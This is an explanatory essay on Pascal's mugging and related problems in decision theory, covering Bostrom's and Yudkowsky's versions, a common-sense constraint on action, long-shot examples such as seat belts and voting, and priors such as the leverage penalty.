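# Using common sense as a limit on action when the stakes are enormous

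## Pascal's mugging and the rule against extreme violations of common sense

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying. Few people who hear the story would pay, but a person who strictly followed the standard method of choosing under uncertainty would, without making any obvious error. Some people respond by limiting the method with a rule, referred to here as the common-sense constraint: one should not take an action that extremely violates common sense, however good it looks by that method.

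### Expected utility

The standard method is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and a credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. To find an act's expected utility, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their credence that the act will lead to it, then adds up the results. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this method expected value theory and describe it as the most common one for judging simple gambles.

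Suppose a traveller can pay £10 extra for a train ticket that is valid on any train. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she will miss the train she has booked and have to buy a new ticket for £80. Her expected loss without the flexible ticket is 0.2 × £80, or £16, so the extra £10 is worth paying. Few people would find this purchase strange, even though she will probably never use the flexibility.

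*Expected Utility Maximization*, a page of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that will certainly save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, or ten lives in expectation. A donor might hesitate, but choosing the gamble is at least reasonable. A third charity might have a one in a million chance of saving 100 million people (100 lives in expectation), and a fourth a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people, most of them in the far future (1,000 lives in expectation). Each option is ten times better in expectation than the one before it, so a donor who maximizes expected utility ends up giving to a project that will almost certainly save nobody. The rule sets no minimum probability of success, because a large enough utility makes up for any probability above zero.

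### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the slide into a three-page dialogue. A mugger stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet, then realizes he has forgotten his gun. He instead offers to pay Pascal double the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds has an expected value of twice what is in the wallet.

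Pascal can reasonably reply that 1 in 1,000 was his probability that the man would bring back 100 livres in return for the 10 in the wallet. A promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to come true, and he doubts that the man has so much money, so his credence falls as the offer grows.

Pascal loses that reply in the rest of the dialogue. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to supply any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal finds this wildly improbable, but the mugger reminds him that people are fallible and that even a bare assurance must count as slight evidence, so Pascal cannot honestly answer "zero". He settles on one in a quadrillion that the man has the powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal loses his wallet because of this second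 answer, which fixes his credence for promises of every size and leaves the mugger free to choose the size afterwards.

The two agree that 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and they call that quantity 1 Util. The sums then run as follows:

- For a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1 Util. Subtract the 1 Util in the wallet and the deal comes out at zero, which makes it exactly fair.
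- For a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 Utils. Subtract the wallet and the surplus is 99 Utils, or "nearly 100" as the mugger puts it.

Pascal gets ninety-nine happy days for 10 livres in expectation, which is an excellent bargain, but his chance of getting anything is only one in 10 quadrillion. He says he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

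Bostrom gives Pascal views that make it hard to refuse the mugger. Pascal sets no upper limit on the total value of happy days, counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for benefits that arrive later. The mugger says he does not strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion and discounting, though it makes his task easier. He does need the value of what he offers to be able to keep growing. If Pascal thought that extra happy days eventually stopped adding value, he would have grounds to refuse.

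### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the name in a blog post two years before the dialogue, as Bostrom acknowledges. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world in which his victim supposedly lives) to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

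The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. Each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. Nobody could write this number out in ordinary digits, even with one atom of the known universe for each digit, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

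Yudkowsky chose it because it is gigantic but can be described very briefly. His target was a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more probable. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, which measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. A hypothesis of K bits gets a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the probability. Magic powers from outside the Matrix take many bits to specify, far more than the English phrase suggests, so the stranger's story starts with a very low prior.

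But the penalty is for the length of the description, and increasing the number of victims adds hardly any length. Suppose one more arrow adds ten bits. The probability then drops by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion (3↑↑3) to the tower (3↑↑↑3), or from the tower to a number that dwarfs it. This is how a payoff can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky's example is a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for any practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3, because each zero removes only one digit from a number that has more digits than anyone could count.

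Yudkowsky's case is harder to escape than Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, so Pascal could refuse on the arithmetic alone if his credence in the offer were below one in 10¹⁸. It is not obviously unreasonable to be that sure that a man in an alley has no magic powers. Yudkowsky's mugger uses up-arrow notation, so the credence would have to shrink as fast as the numbers in that notation grow. A prior that depends only on length of description cannot shrink that fast.

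Bostrom's version has its own advantage. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) observes that a person who resolves in advance to ignore all blackmail has an answer to Yudkowsky's threat, whatever the numbers. That policy does not help Bostrom's Pascal, who by the end is being offered a trade rather than threatened, and has to decide whether the trade is a good one.

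Yudkowsky also worried that an artificial intelligence built on such a prior could not dismiss the stranger as a person would, and Bostrom later warned that a superintelligent machine with a flawed decision theory could do harm.

### The difference from Pascal's wager

The historical Pascal argued, in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*, that a prudent person should try to believe in God. The believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only something finite if not. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the size of that probability doesn't affect the argument.

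The infinite reward makes Pascal's wager strong, but it also makes the wager easy to object to. There are many possible gods, including Yudkowsky's "Professor God", who admits only atheists to heaven. If each offers an infinite reward, every course of action has the same infinite expectation, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another. A critic can also deny that infinite values make sense. Bostrom's Pascal tells the mugger that he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity and has seen worrying critiques of "Pascal's Wager", but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite.

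When the payoffs are finite, the rival possibilities no longer cancel as easily. Another hidden power might kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim *does* pay, but the two threats balance only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Even a tiny difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration in the victim's life.

### The responses, and the constraint

People who have thought about the problem fall into roughly five camps.

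- Some would pay, at least in principle: the writer of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* would take the gamble if the tiny chance were real, but thinks that almost nobody could ever be confident that it was.
- Others lower the probability, by adopting a prior that shrinks as the claimed stakes grow; *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a prior of this kind, and another form of the idea, the leverage penalty, ties the reduction to the number of people one is supposed to be able to affect.
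- Others limit the value, holding that there is a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, so that the mugger runs out of things to promise.
- Others ignore the probability once it falls below some threshold, a view that Beckstead and Thomas trace to the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton.
- The last camp follows common sense, and refuses to pay because paying is absurd, whether or not anyone can find the mistake in the sum.

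The first four camps either accept the calculation or revise one of its parts. The common-sense camp leaves the calculation unchanged but limits what it may decide. Its rule is that one should not take an action that extremely violates common sense, whatever the action's calculated expected utility.

The rule restricts actions, not beliefs, so Pascal can refuse to hand over his wallet without lowering his credence of one in 10 quadrillion. The word "extremely" allows acts that are merely odd, such as giving to the charity with the 1% chance. The word "whatever" makes common sense a veto, which is necessary for the rule to work here. Suppose Pascal instead weighed absurdity against the benefits and gave it a penalty of a million Utils, which is very large for a little foolishness. The mugger would then promise 10²³ happy days, worth ten million Utils at Pascal's credence, and Pascal would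 hand over his wallet.

This is also a stronger claim than the familiar advice not to calculate everything. *Expected value*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents expected value as a theoretical tool and says that rules of thumb, or even gut intuitions, often serve better in practice. Those shortcuts are meant to save time and approximate the answer a good calculation would give. But someone who accepts the common-sense constraint refuses the mugger even after the calculation is finished and everyone agrees on the result.

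More people seem to follow the rule than have stated it, and it is hard to find a canonical version. Yudkowsky acts on something like it when he writes that "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" to such a mugger. He was reporting which conviction he would give up first, not proposing a principle, and he said that he might have an answer if he could formalise whatever internal criterion was making him refuse. Bostrom's dialogue ends after the mugger gets the wallet, without comment from Bostrom.

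*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013), a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, comes closest to a worked-out policy. Beckstead found that the obvious principles for weighing tiny chances against enormous values contradict one another, and he had no solution. He advised people to keep using the inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", since nobody knows a consistent set that does better. In practice this means a mixed strategy of calculating boldly where that seems plausible and being cautious elsewhere. Taste plays much the same role in this strategy as common sense does in the constraint. But Beckstead did not advise people simply to follow their intuitions, and one section of the dissertation is headed "Against the intuition-based approach". The constraint is a flat veto, which is blunter than his position, and anyone who adopts it needs to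 give a defence that he did not supply.

### Three things "common sense" can mean

Common sense can mean an immediate verdict on a case. A person hears the mugger's offer and sees at once that paying would be silly, before forming any view about why. Yudkowsky writes that it does not *feel* to him as if 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, even at a tiny probability. He could only guess at the reason, perhaps an instinct against arguments that anyone could use to exploit him, a dislike of plans that lose in the most probable case, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities.

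Common sense can also mean a stock of widely shared beliefs and habits of reasoning. Beckstead uses it in this sense in *Common sense as a prior* (2013), where he recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls the combined reasoning standards of such people "elite common sense". As a rough guide to whose opinions to consult, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. He grants that these standards are often wrong, but claims they are more reliable than the private standards of nearly any one person.

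The essay offers common sense as a starting point for belief, which evidence can move, rather than as a veto on action. Beckstead thinks the approach is weakest where defying conventional opinion has a large upside and little downside, and where one will soon find out whether the bet was right. He was thinking of start-up companies and scientific hypotheses, but Bostrom's mugging also fits the description, with its vast promised reward, its price of 10 livres and a result due the next day. The cases differ in that the mugger would have trouble persuading a fair number of sensible people that his offer is worth trying, which Beckstead says someone with a really good unconventional idea can usually do.

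"Common sense" can also refer to ordinary morality, such as keeping promises, helping people in need and not hurting the innocent. This doesn't help with the mugging, because giving a stranger 10 livres breaks no moral rule, and it might even be kind if the stranger has orphans to support, as the mugger claims at one point. Ordinary morality would weigh strongly against the deal if the mugger wanted Pascal to beat up the next passer-by in exchange for all those happy days. But it offers little guidance about amounts. The essay *Commonsense good, creative good* gives the example of two donations, one that helps a hundred people and one that helps a thousand just as much. By common sense, both are simply good, though the second is plainly about ten times better.

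So the constraint depends mainly on the immediate verdict. Shared opinion is a useful check on that verdict, because one person's sense of the absurd may be only a quirk or a failure of imagination. A verdict has a better claim to be called common sense if a wide range of sensible people would still endorse it after hearing the mugger's whole argument.

### Two difficulties for the rule

It is unclear whether anyone can state the rule precisely and follow it without contradiction. The rule gives no measure of how extreme a violation of common sense is. In the series of charities above, the certain rescue is sensible and the one-in-a-trillion project looks mad, but with enough charities in between, each would look much like the one before it and have a higher expected value. Wherever the veto begins, it will separate two options that seem nearly alike. Giving up expected utility does not remove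 the difficulty either. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable properties, whether or not it multiplies probabilities by values. Someone who refuses the mugger on grounds of common sense must still accept at least one of these properties if they want to rank such options.

The common-sense verdict may also be unreliable when the numbers are this large. In an interview with the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (*Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*), Beckstead argues that intuitive moral judgements are less reliable than one might have hoped. He thinks that when many lives are at stake, people respond to the proportion saved when they should respond to the number. If people cannot register the difference between a billion lives and 3↑↑↑↑3, their calm about the larger number may only reflect that inability.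 Yudkowsky asked in the same post whether he was the one making the mistake. But distrusting the intuition does not make the calculation trustworthy, since Pascal came up with his figure of one in 10 quadrillion on the spot, when a stranger pressed him for a number.

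## Telling a Pascal's mugging from an ordinary long shot

The common-sense constraint is meant for cases in which a tiny credence in a vast payoff gives a foolish act the highest expected value. Most high-stakes decisions are not like that. A long shot, meaning an act with a small chance of a large benefit, can be sensible, and a person who rejects every long shot will miss some very good ones. So the first step is to work out which kind of case one faces.

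### High stakes without tiny probabilities

People often call an argument a Pascal's mugging just because it involves big numbers. Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term for this reason. He complained that people were using it for the feeling of being mugged by a high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the appeal had a low chance of success. He had described a similar mistake in 2009, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. People hear of a gamble with a big payoff and dismiss it as another Pascal's wager, even though the size of the payoff was never the wager's flaw and a very large payoff can also be quite likely.

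The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* defends an argument about insects that many readers had called a Pascal's mugging. The argument is that there are about 10¹⁸ insects, so even a 10% credence that they feel intense pain implies that nearly all the expected intense pain in the world is theirs. Nobody thinks a 10% chance is small enough to ignore when it is the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette with a ten-chamber gun. A reader might still think that 10% is too high, or that an insect's pain matters very little, but those are ordinary objections to the argument's inputs. The post also suggests that people use the label selectively, when a conclusion would require them to change how they live. Its author has never heard anyone apply it to the claim that the war in Ukraine is bad partly because it could turn nuclear.

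*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about public warnings. It compares warnings about artificial intelligence with those that engineers gave NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and argues that a possible catastrophe deserves attention at a lower probability than a minor mishap does. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything that someone claimed could cause a big enough disaster. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

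Yudkowsky also drew a line based on the size of the payoff. The universe within range of telescopes contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he thinks ordinary hypotheses about it, taken at face value, do not create the problem he had in mind. He thinks the problem does arise with a number as large as a googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

He draws the line there because his prior gives lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions. About 332 bits are enough to bring the probability down to one in a googol. The stranger's story could easily need more than that, so an offer to save a googol lives may have a very small expected value. To offset a googolplex of lives, the description would need to be more than a googol bits long, and the stranger's story is nowhere near that length.

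This line separates payoffs that can outrun such a prior from those that cannot, but it does not separate sensible acts from foolish ones. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives up his wallet for a promised 10¹⁸ happy days, which is a small payoff by this standard.

### Small probabilities that common sense accepts

Drivers wear seat belts on trips where they will almost certainly not need them. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo (2018) estimates that on a 100-mile drive, a seat belt has about a one in a million chance of saving the driver's life. American roads have roughly ten deaths per billion miles, and he assumes that going without a belt doubles a person's risk.

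Safety engineers work with similar odds. Airliners can fly and land after losing an engine, and pilots practise for an engine failure that most of them will never face. Kokotajlo gives the example of nuclear power. Existing plants have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year, and engineers spend many hours and a lot of money to reduce that to about 1 in 10 million in the newest designs. Most people would think less of an engineer who didn't try to reduce the risk.

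Voting is the example that people have studied most closely. The statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleagues argue that a vote is worth casting for its effect on the result if the voter cares about other people. Science News' *Counting how votes count* sets out the sum:

- Suppose that the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit is $100 × 300 million, or $30 billion.
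- Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The expected social value of the vote is $30 billion ÷ 10 million, or $3,000.

Voting is worth a short trip if the voter counts the benefit to everyone, even though her vote will almost certainly make no difference. It is worth only a thousandth of a cent if she counts just her own $100 share.

There is a basis for estimating the chance that one vote will decide an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it was, and got about 1 in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado. *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) makes a similar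 estimate for the House of Representatives. In a close district with 200,000 voters, the margin might fall anywhere between 20,000 votes one way and 20,000 the other, so one vote has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of deciding the seat. If there is also a 2% chance that the House will split 218 to 217, the vote has about a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding who controls it.

The estimated value of a vote still depends heavily on the assumptions. The 2018 article puts the chance of swinging a presidential election below 1 in a billion in states such as California and Kansas, which reduces the $3,000 to less than $30. *Why vote?* (Gelman, 2005) gets $30 by instead dividing the benefit by 100, because people care less about others than about themselves. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) values a vote in a battleground state at $30,000 to $50,000, which requires a benefit of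 at least $1,000 per person at odds of 1 in 10 million.

The argument still holds for large electorates. In a close race, doubling the number of voters roughly halves the chance of a tie, but it also doubles the number of people who benefit. Gelman discusses a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. He shows that in a simple majority election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. One reader objected that evidence of a rigged count would reduce the chance to zero. That seems right, but it shows only that the probability depends on what the voter knows.

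Common sense may accept voting for reasons other than these odds. The political scientist Morris Fiorina told Science News that people who vote to affect the outcome are deluding themselves, and that they really vote for satisfaction or from a sense of duty. Edlin answered that the hope of affecting the outcome is reasonable whatever people's motives are. I think Fiorina's point weakens voting as evidence of what common sense accepts, even if the arithmetic is right.

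The seat belt example has a different weakness, which is that drivers wear belts on thousands of trips. By Kokotajlo's figures, a belt has about a 1 in 200 chance of saving the driver's life over 500,000 miles of driving, which is not tiny. Perhaps common sense approves of the habit and not of the single act. But a driver who dismissed the one-in-a-million risk on each trip as too small to matter would never form the habit.

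Kokotajlo uses these examples to defend projects that aim to protect the long-term future, mainly by reducing the risk of human extinction. He takes AI safety research as the most speculative case and cites models that give one extra researcher between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe. That range includes the odds for seat belts and for voting. He argues that it is hard to find a principle that rules out the research without also ruling out seat belts and voting. He also warns that gut feeling can mislead. A mugging and a plan to prevent extinction feel alike because both involve enormous payoffs, even when the plan's chance of success is no lower than the chance of swinging an election with the same donation.

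Kokotajlo's argument depends on those estimates. If the real chance is one in a trillion trillion, the comparison no longer works as a defense of the research, though he would then say this is an empirical dispute about the odds.

### The reversal test

The reversal test applies the same reasoning to an incompatible act. If the reasoning supports that act equally well, it gives no reason to choose either one. The test comes from the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, which the blog post *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* discusses.

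In Kokotajlo's version, the mugger says that five dollars will save an enormous number of people in another dimension. But giving the five dollars to a malaria charity might save a child who grows up to discover a way into other dimensions and rescues just as many people there. Both stories require a long series of unlikely events, and it is far from obvious that the mugger's is more probable.

The test works best when the only support for a claim is that nobody can rule it out, because nobody can rule out the opposite claim either. Evidence can make one of the two more likely. Giving to a competent organisation that works on extinction risks is more likely to prevent extinction than saving a random child who might one day do so. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but crash records show that belts save many more people than they kill.

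In the voting sum, a vote can't help both candidates equally, because election officials add it to the total of the candidate who received it. The symmetry could still hold if the voter can't tell which candidate is better. A voter who is 60% sure that her candidate is worth $100 more per person than the rival, and 40% sure that he is worth $100 less, should expect a gain of only $20 per person. Her vote is then worth $600 instead of $3,000, and it would be worth nothing if she were only 50% sure.

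A failed reversal test is a good sign that an estimate is poorly supported, but it does not prove that the expected values cancel. In Bostrom's dialogue, paying for a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days was worth 100 Utils in expectation, and the wallet was worth 1. If Pascal decides that refusing is 99% as likely as paying to bring the same reward, refusing is worth 99 Utils plus the wallet, and the two acts tie. But if the mugger then multiplies his offer by ten, paying is worth 1,000 Utils and refusing 991, so expected value favors paying even though paying is only slightly more likely to bring the reward.

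### Balfour's second mugger

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) presents the hardest case for these tests. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal, who also maximizes expected utility, that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease, and that the brewery that makes the beer needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish developing the vaccine that would stop it.

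The mugger first gets Pascal to agree on the stakes, using published work on the long-term future. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any time, around 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still live. Pascal then assigns a probability of one in a billion to the plague, and one in a million to the story about the pint if the plague is real. The product is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), so the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

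Pascal objects that humanity might survive the plague and die out later anyway, which he thinks is 99% likely. The mugger divides by 100 to account for this and still has a tenth of a life left, which he values at 200 days. Pascal then buys the pint. The mugger's figure is wrong, since a tenth of the 20,000 days he allows for a life is 2,000.

This mugger's offer lacks most of the signs that marked the first one as a mugging. He claims no magic powers, and plagues, vaccines and unpaid bills all exist. His payoff is far below Yudkowsky's threshold of 10⁸⁰. It also comes from estimates that Pascal can check, so the mugger can't raise it after hearing Pascal's credence. The reversal test is less decisive too, because the story includes a specific way for the pint to help, and Pascal has no equally detailed story in which refusing to buy it saves everyone.

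Balfour then addresses the reversal test. The mugger warns Pascal that driving to one of two shops would take him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange branding might put some future leader in an aggressive mood and lead to a rash decision. The mugger denies that the two risks are exactly equal and argues that any difference, multiplied by the whole future, outweighs the price and quality of the groceries. Pascal would have to examine every action in this way, and might even have to commit murder if the calculation came out in favour of it.

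One reply comes from *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which discusses the risks of physics experiments. It says that before being swayed by a huge expected value, people need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses with similar or higher expected values. Pascal has an upper bound on the impact but no lower bound on the probability, because he made up both credences at the bar. If the true figure is 10⁻²⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the pint is worth less than two seconds of life, even before he allows for later extinction.

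Considering other hypotheses also gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger, because two pounds given to a real programme for preventing pandemics would probably do more to prevent extinction than buying the pint. But this reasoning doesn't bring him back to common sense, since he would still have to give up nearly everything else for small changes in the risk of extinction.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, questions the payoff instead, because any effort to secure a long and happy future also raises the chance of a long and miserable one. Balfour's Pascal agreed without argument that the vast majority of future lives would be worth living. If he is unsure of that, the pint is worth much less, and he would need evidence about what the future will be like to know how much less.

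None of this fully resolves the case of the second mugger. The constraint gives only a weak reason to refuse him the pint, because buying a stranger a drink is hardly an extreme violation of common sense. It applies more strongly in the second half of the dialogue, where the same reasoning could lead Pascal to murder.

### A checklist

A person who faces a large calculated value can go through these questions in order:

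1. **How likely is the payoff, leaving its size aside?** A 10% or 1% chance is not a mugging, however large the stakes.
2. **Where does the probability come from?** Records or a known mechanism can support a very small number, as they do for seat belts and close elections. A figure that someone invented under pressure may be wrong by many powers of ten.
3. **What limits the payoff?** If the person making the claim can raise it at will, or if it exceeds anything the known universe could hold, the case looks like a mugging.
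4. **Does the same reasoning support an incompatible act?** If it does, look for evidence that favours one act over the other.
5. **Is there a better way to pursue the same goal?** If there is, the calculation does not favour the original proposal.
6. **Does a foolish act still come out best, on the strength of a tiny and poorly supported probability?** If so, treat the case as a Pascal's mugging, and try to correct the estimate before turning to the constraint.

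## Correcting the estimate before overruling it

If a foolish act still comes out best after the checklist, the probability behind it may be wrong. Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet because he settled on a probability of one in 10 quadrillion before he knew what the mugger would promise. If a reasonable probability falls fast enough as the promise grows, keeping the wallet has the higher expected utility, and Pascal needs no separate rule to justify refusing.

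### A credence that falls as the promise grows

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. Their Pascal won't name one figure for every promise, which he compares to a game of naming the higher number that the second player always wins. He offers a function instead. If the mugger promises x days of bliss, Pascal's credence that they will arrive is

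1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)).

For a promise of a single day, the credence is about one in a billion. The expected gain is the credence multiplied by x, the number of days promised. It stays below a millionth of a day however large x is, so no promise is worth 10 livres.

The mugger then introduces his Boss, who assures Pascal that if the mugger promises x days, another 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising him the same. Pascal gives this story a chance of one in 1,000 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁸), which turns out to be too high. For a promise of 100 days, his function makes each colleague's promise worth about 10⁻⁷ days. There are about 10³⁰ colleagues, so even after dividing by 10¹⁸ he should expect around 100,000 days of bliss.

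Pascal responds by replacing x with 2ˣ in his function, which makes the expected gain negligible again. But the mugger points out that Pascal was content with the old function a minute ago. Pascal admits that his only reason for the new one is that it gives the answer he wants.

Hiller and Hasan defend Pascal's refusal with a version of the reversal test, in which other strangers might reward him for refusing. They also point out that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need 10 livres, so the demand for the wallet is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. That is a good reason to lower the credence in the mugger's story, but it may not lower it enough, because the mugger can offset a millionfold drop in likelihood by promising a million times more.

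### The complexity prior

Pascal needs a prior that he would have chosen even if he had never met a mugger. An obvious candidate is the complexity prior, the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million, and evidence that is a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises it to even odds.

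This prior easily handles promises that grow by multiplication. Suppose again that each step up in the promise takes ten bits. The table compares a promise that grows tenfold at each step with one that grows by repeated exponentiation, where each new payoff is 10 raised to the power of the previous one.

| Bits | Prior | Tenfold payoff | Expected value | Exponentiated payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
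| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| 30 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1 followed by 10 billion zeros | 1 followed by 9,999,999,991 zeros |

In the last row, the prior removes only nine of the payoff's 10 billion zeros. A larger penalty per step would not help for long, because the number of zeros in each payoff equals the size of the previous payoff.

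Yudkowsky thought this problem was worse than losing five dollars. The expected utility of an act is a sum over every hypothesis about what the act might do. If more complex hypotheses keep adding larger amounts, the sum doesn't converge. This happens whether a person pays the mugger or refuses, because under some hypothesis, refusing has a gigantic payoff too. So a person with this prior and no limit on value can't use expected utility to justify keeping her money. Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above one, so more complex hypotheses add less and less.

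### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty on influence, under which the prior probability that a given person can decide the fate of N people is about 1/N. If a million lives depend on one button, only one person can be standing at it, so someone who knows nothing yet about her own position should put her chance of being that person at one in a million. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this with a threat to 20 quadrillion people. Anyone who really faced that mugger would have more influence than Hitler, Stalin, Napoleon and Mao combined, and almost none of the 20 quadrillion could be in the same position.

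The size of the promise then drops out of the calculation:

- Before any evidence, the expected number of lives saved is N × 1/N, or 1.
- Suppose the mugger produces evidence that is a billion times likelier if he is telling the truth than if he is not. For a very large N, the credence rises to about 10⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved is N × 10⁹/N, or a billion.

The mugger can raise the value of his offer only by giving better evidence for it, not by adding arrows to make his number larger.

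The penalty alone doesn't justify refusing the mugger, however, because one expected life for five dollars would still be a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles, asking the mugger to save only a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times more likely to be true, so she still expects to save one life. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe, the offer is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lives before any evidence is considered. He thought the combination would also make the sum over hypotheses converge, and he knew of no better prior.

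*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers how steep the penalty should be. If the probability shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can always win by promising more. If it shrinks faster, a person may refuse to pay $20 for a large reward but agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for a small one. The page argues for a penalty exactly proportional to the reward because this would avoid the reversal. But Yudkowsky's customer shows that the reversal can still happen, because every offer then has the same expected reward, and a person who thinks it too small for $20 may still think it worth a penny.

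One objection on the same page is that a prior of 1/N would make us despair about ordinary problems. Climate change may affect trillions of people over the coming centuries, so we would have to start by putting our chance of doing anything about it at one in trillions. But a prior of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome, and climate science supplies far more. An infinite universe raises a harder objection, because if there are infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect N others, and the counting argument behind the penalty no longer works.

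### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky also raised the best-known objection to the leverage penalty, which he called Pascal's Muggle after the Harry Potter word for people without magic. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle replies that the chance of this is about one in a googolplex. The sky then tears open, people in the next street scream, and the stranger offers to rearrange the planets so that astronomers can confirm that they moved. The Muggle still refuses, because she would need about a googol bits of evidence to change her mind, more than her senses could ever provide. The chance that she was hallucinating the whole scene would also always be greater than one in a googolplex.

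A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The Muggle works out that if they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Anyone alive today who might help or harm humanity's survival would then have enormous influence. So she rejects the equations, and no experiment could persuade her to accept them.

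One reply is that the Muggle has misapplied her own prior. She is right to keep a tiny credence after the sky opens, but by the sum above, evidence of a billion to one makes the offer worth a billion lives, or at least a great many if the complexity penalty is modest, so she should pay. This gives sensible behaviour, but Yudkowsky found it suspicious that she would hand over the money while still almost certain that it would do no good.

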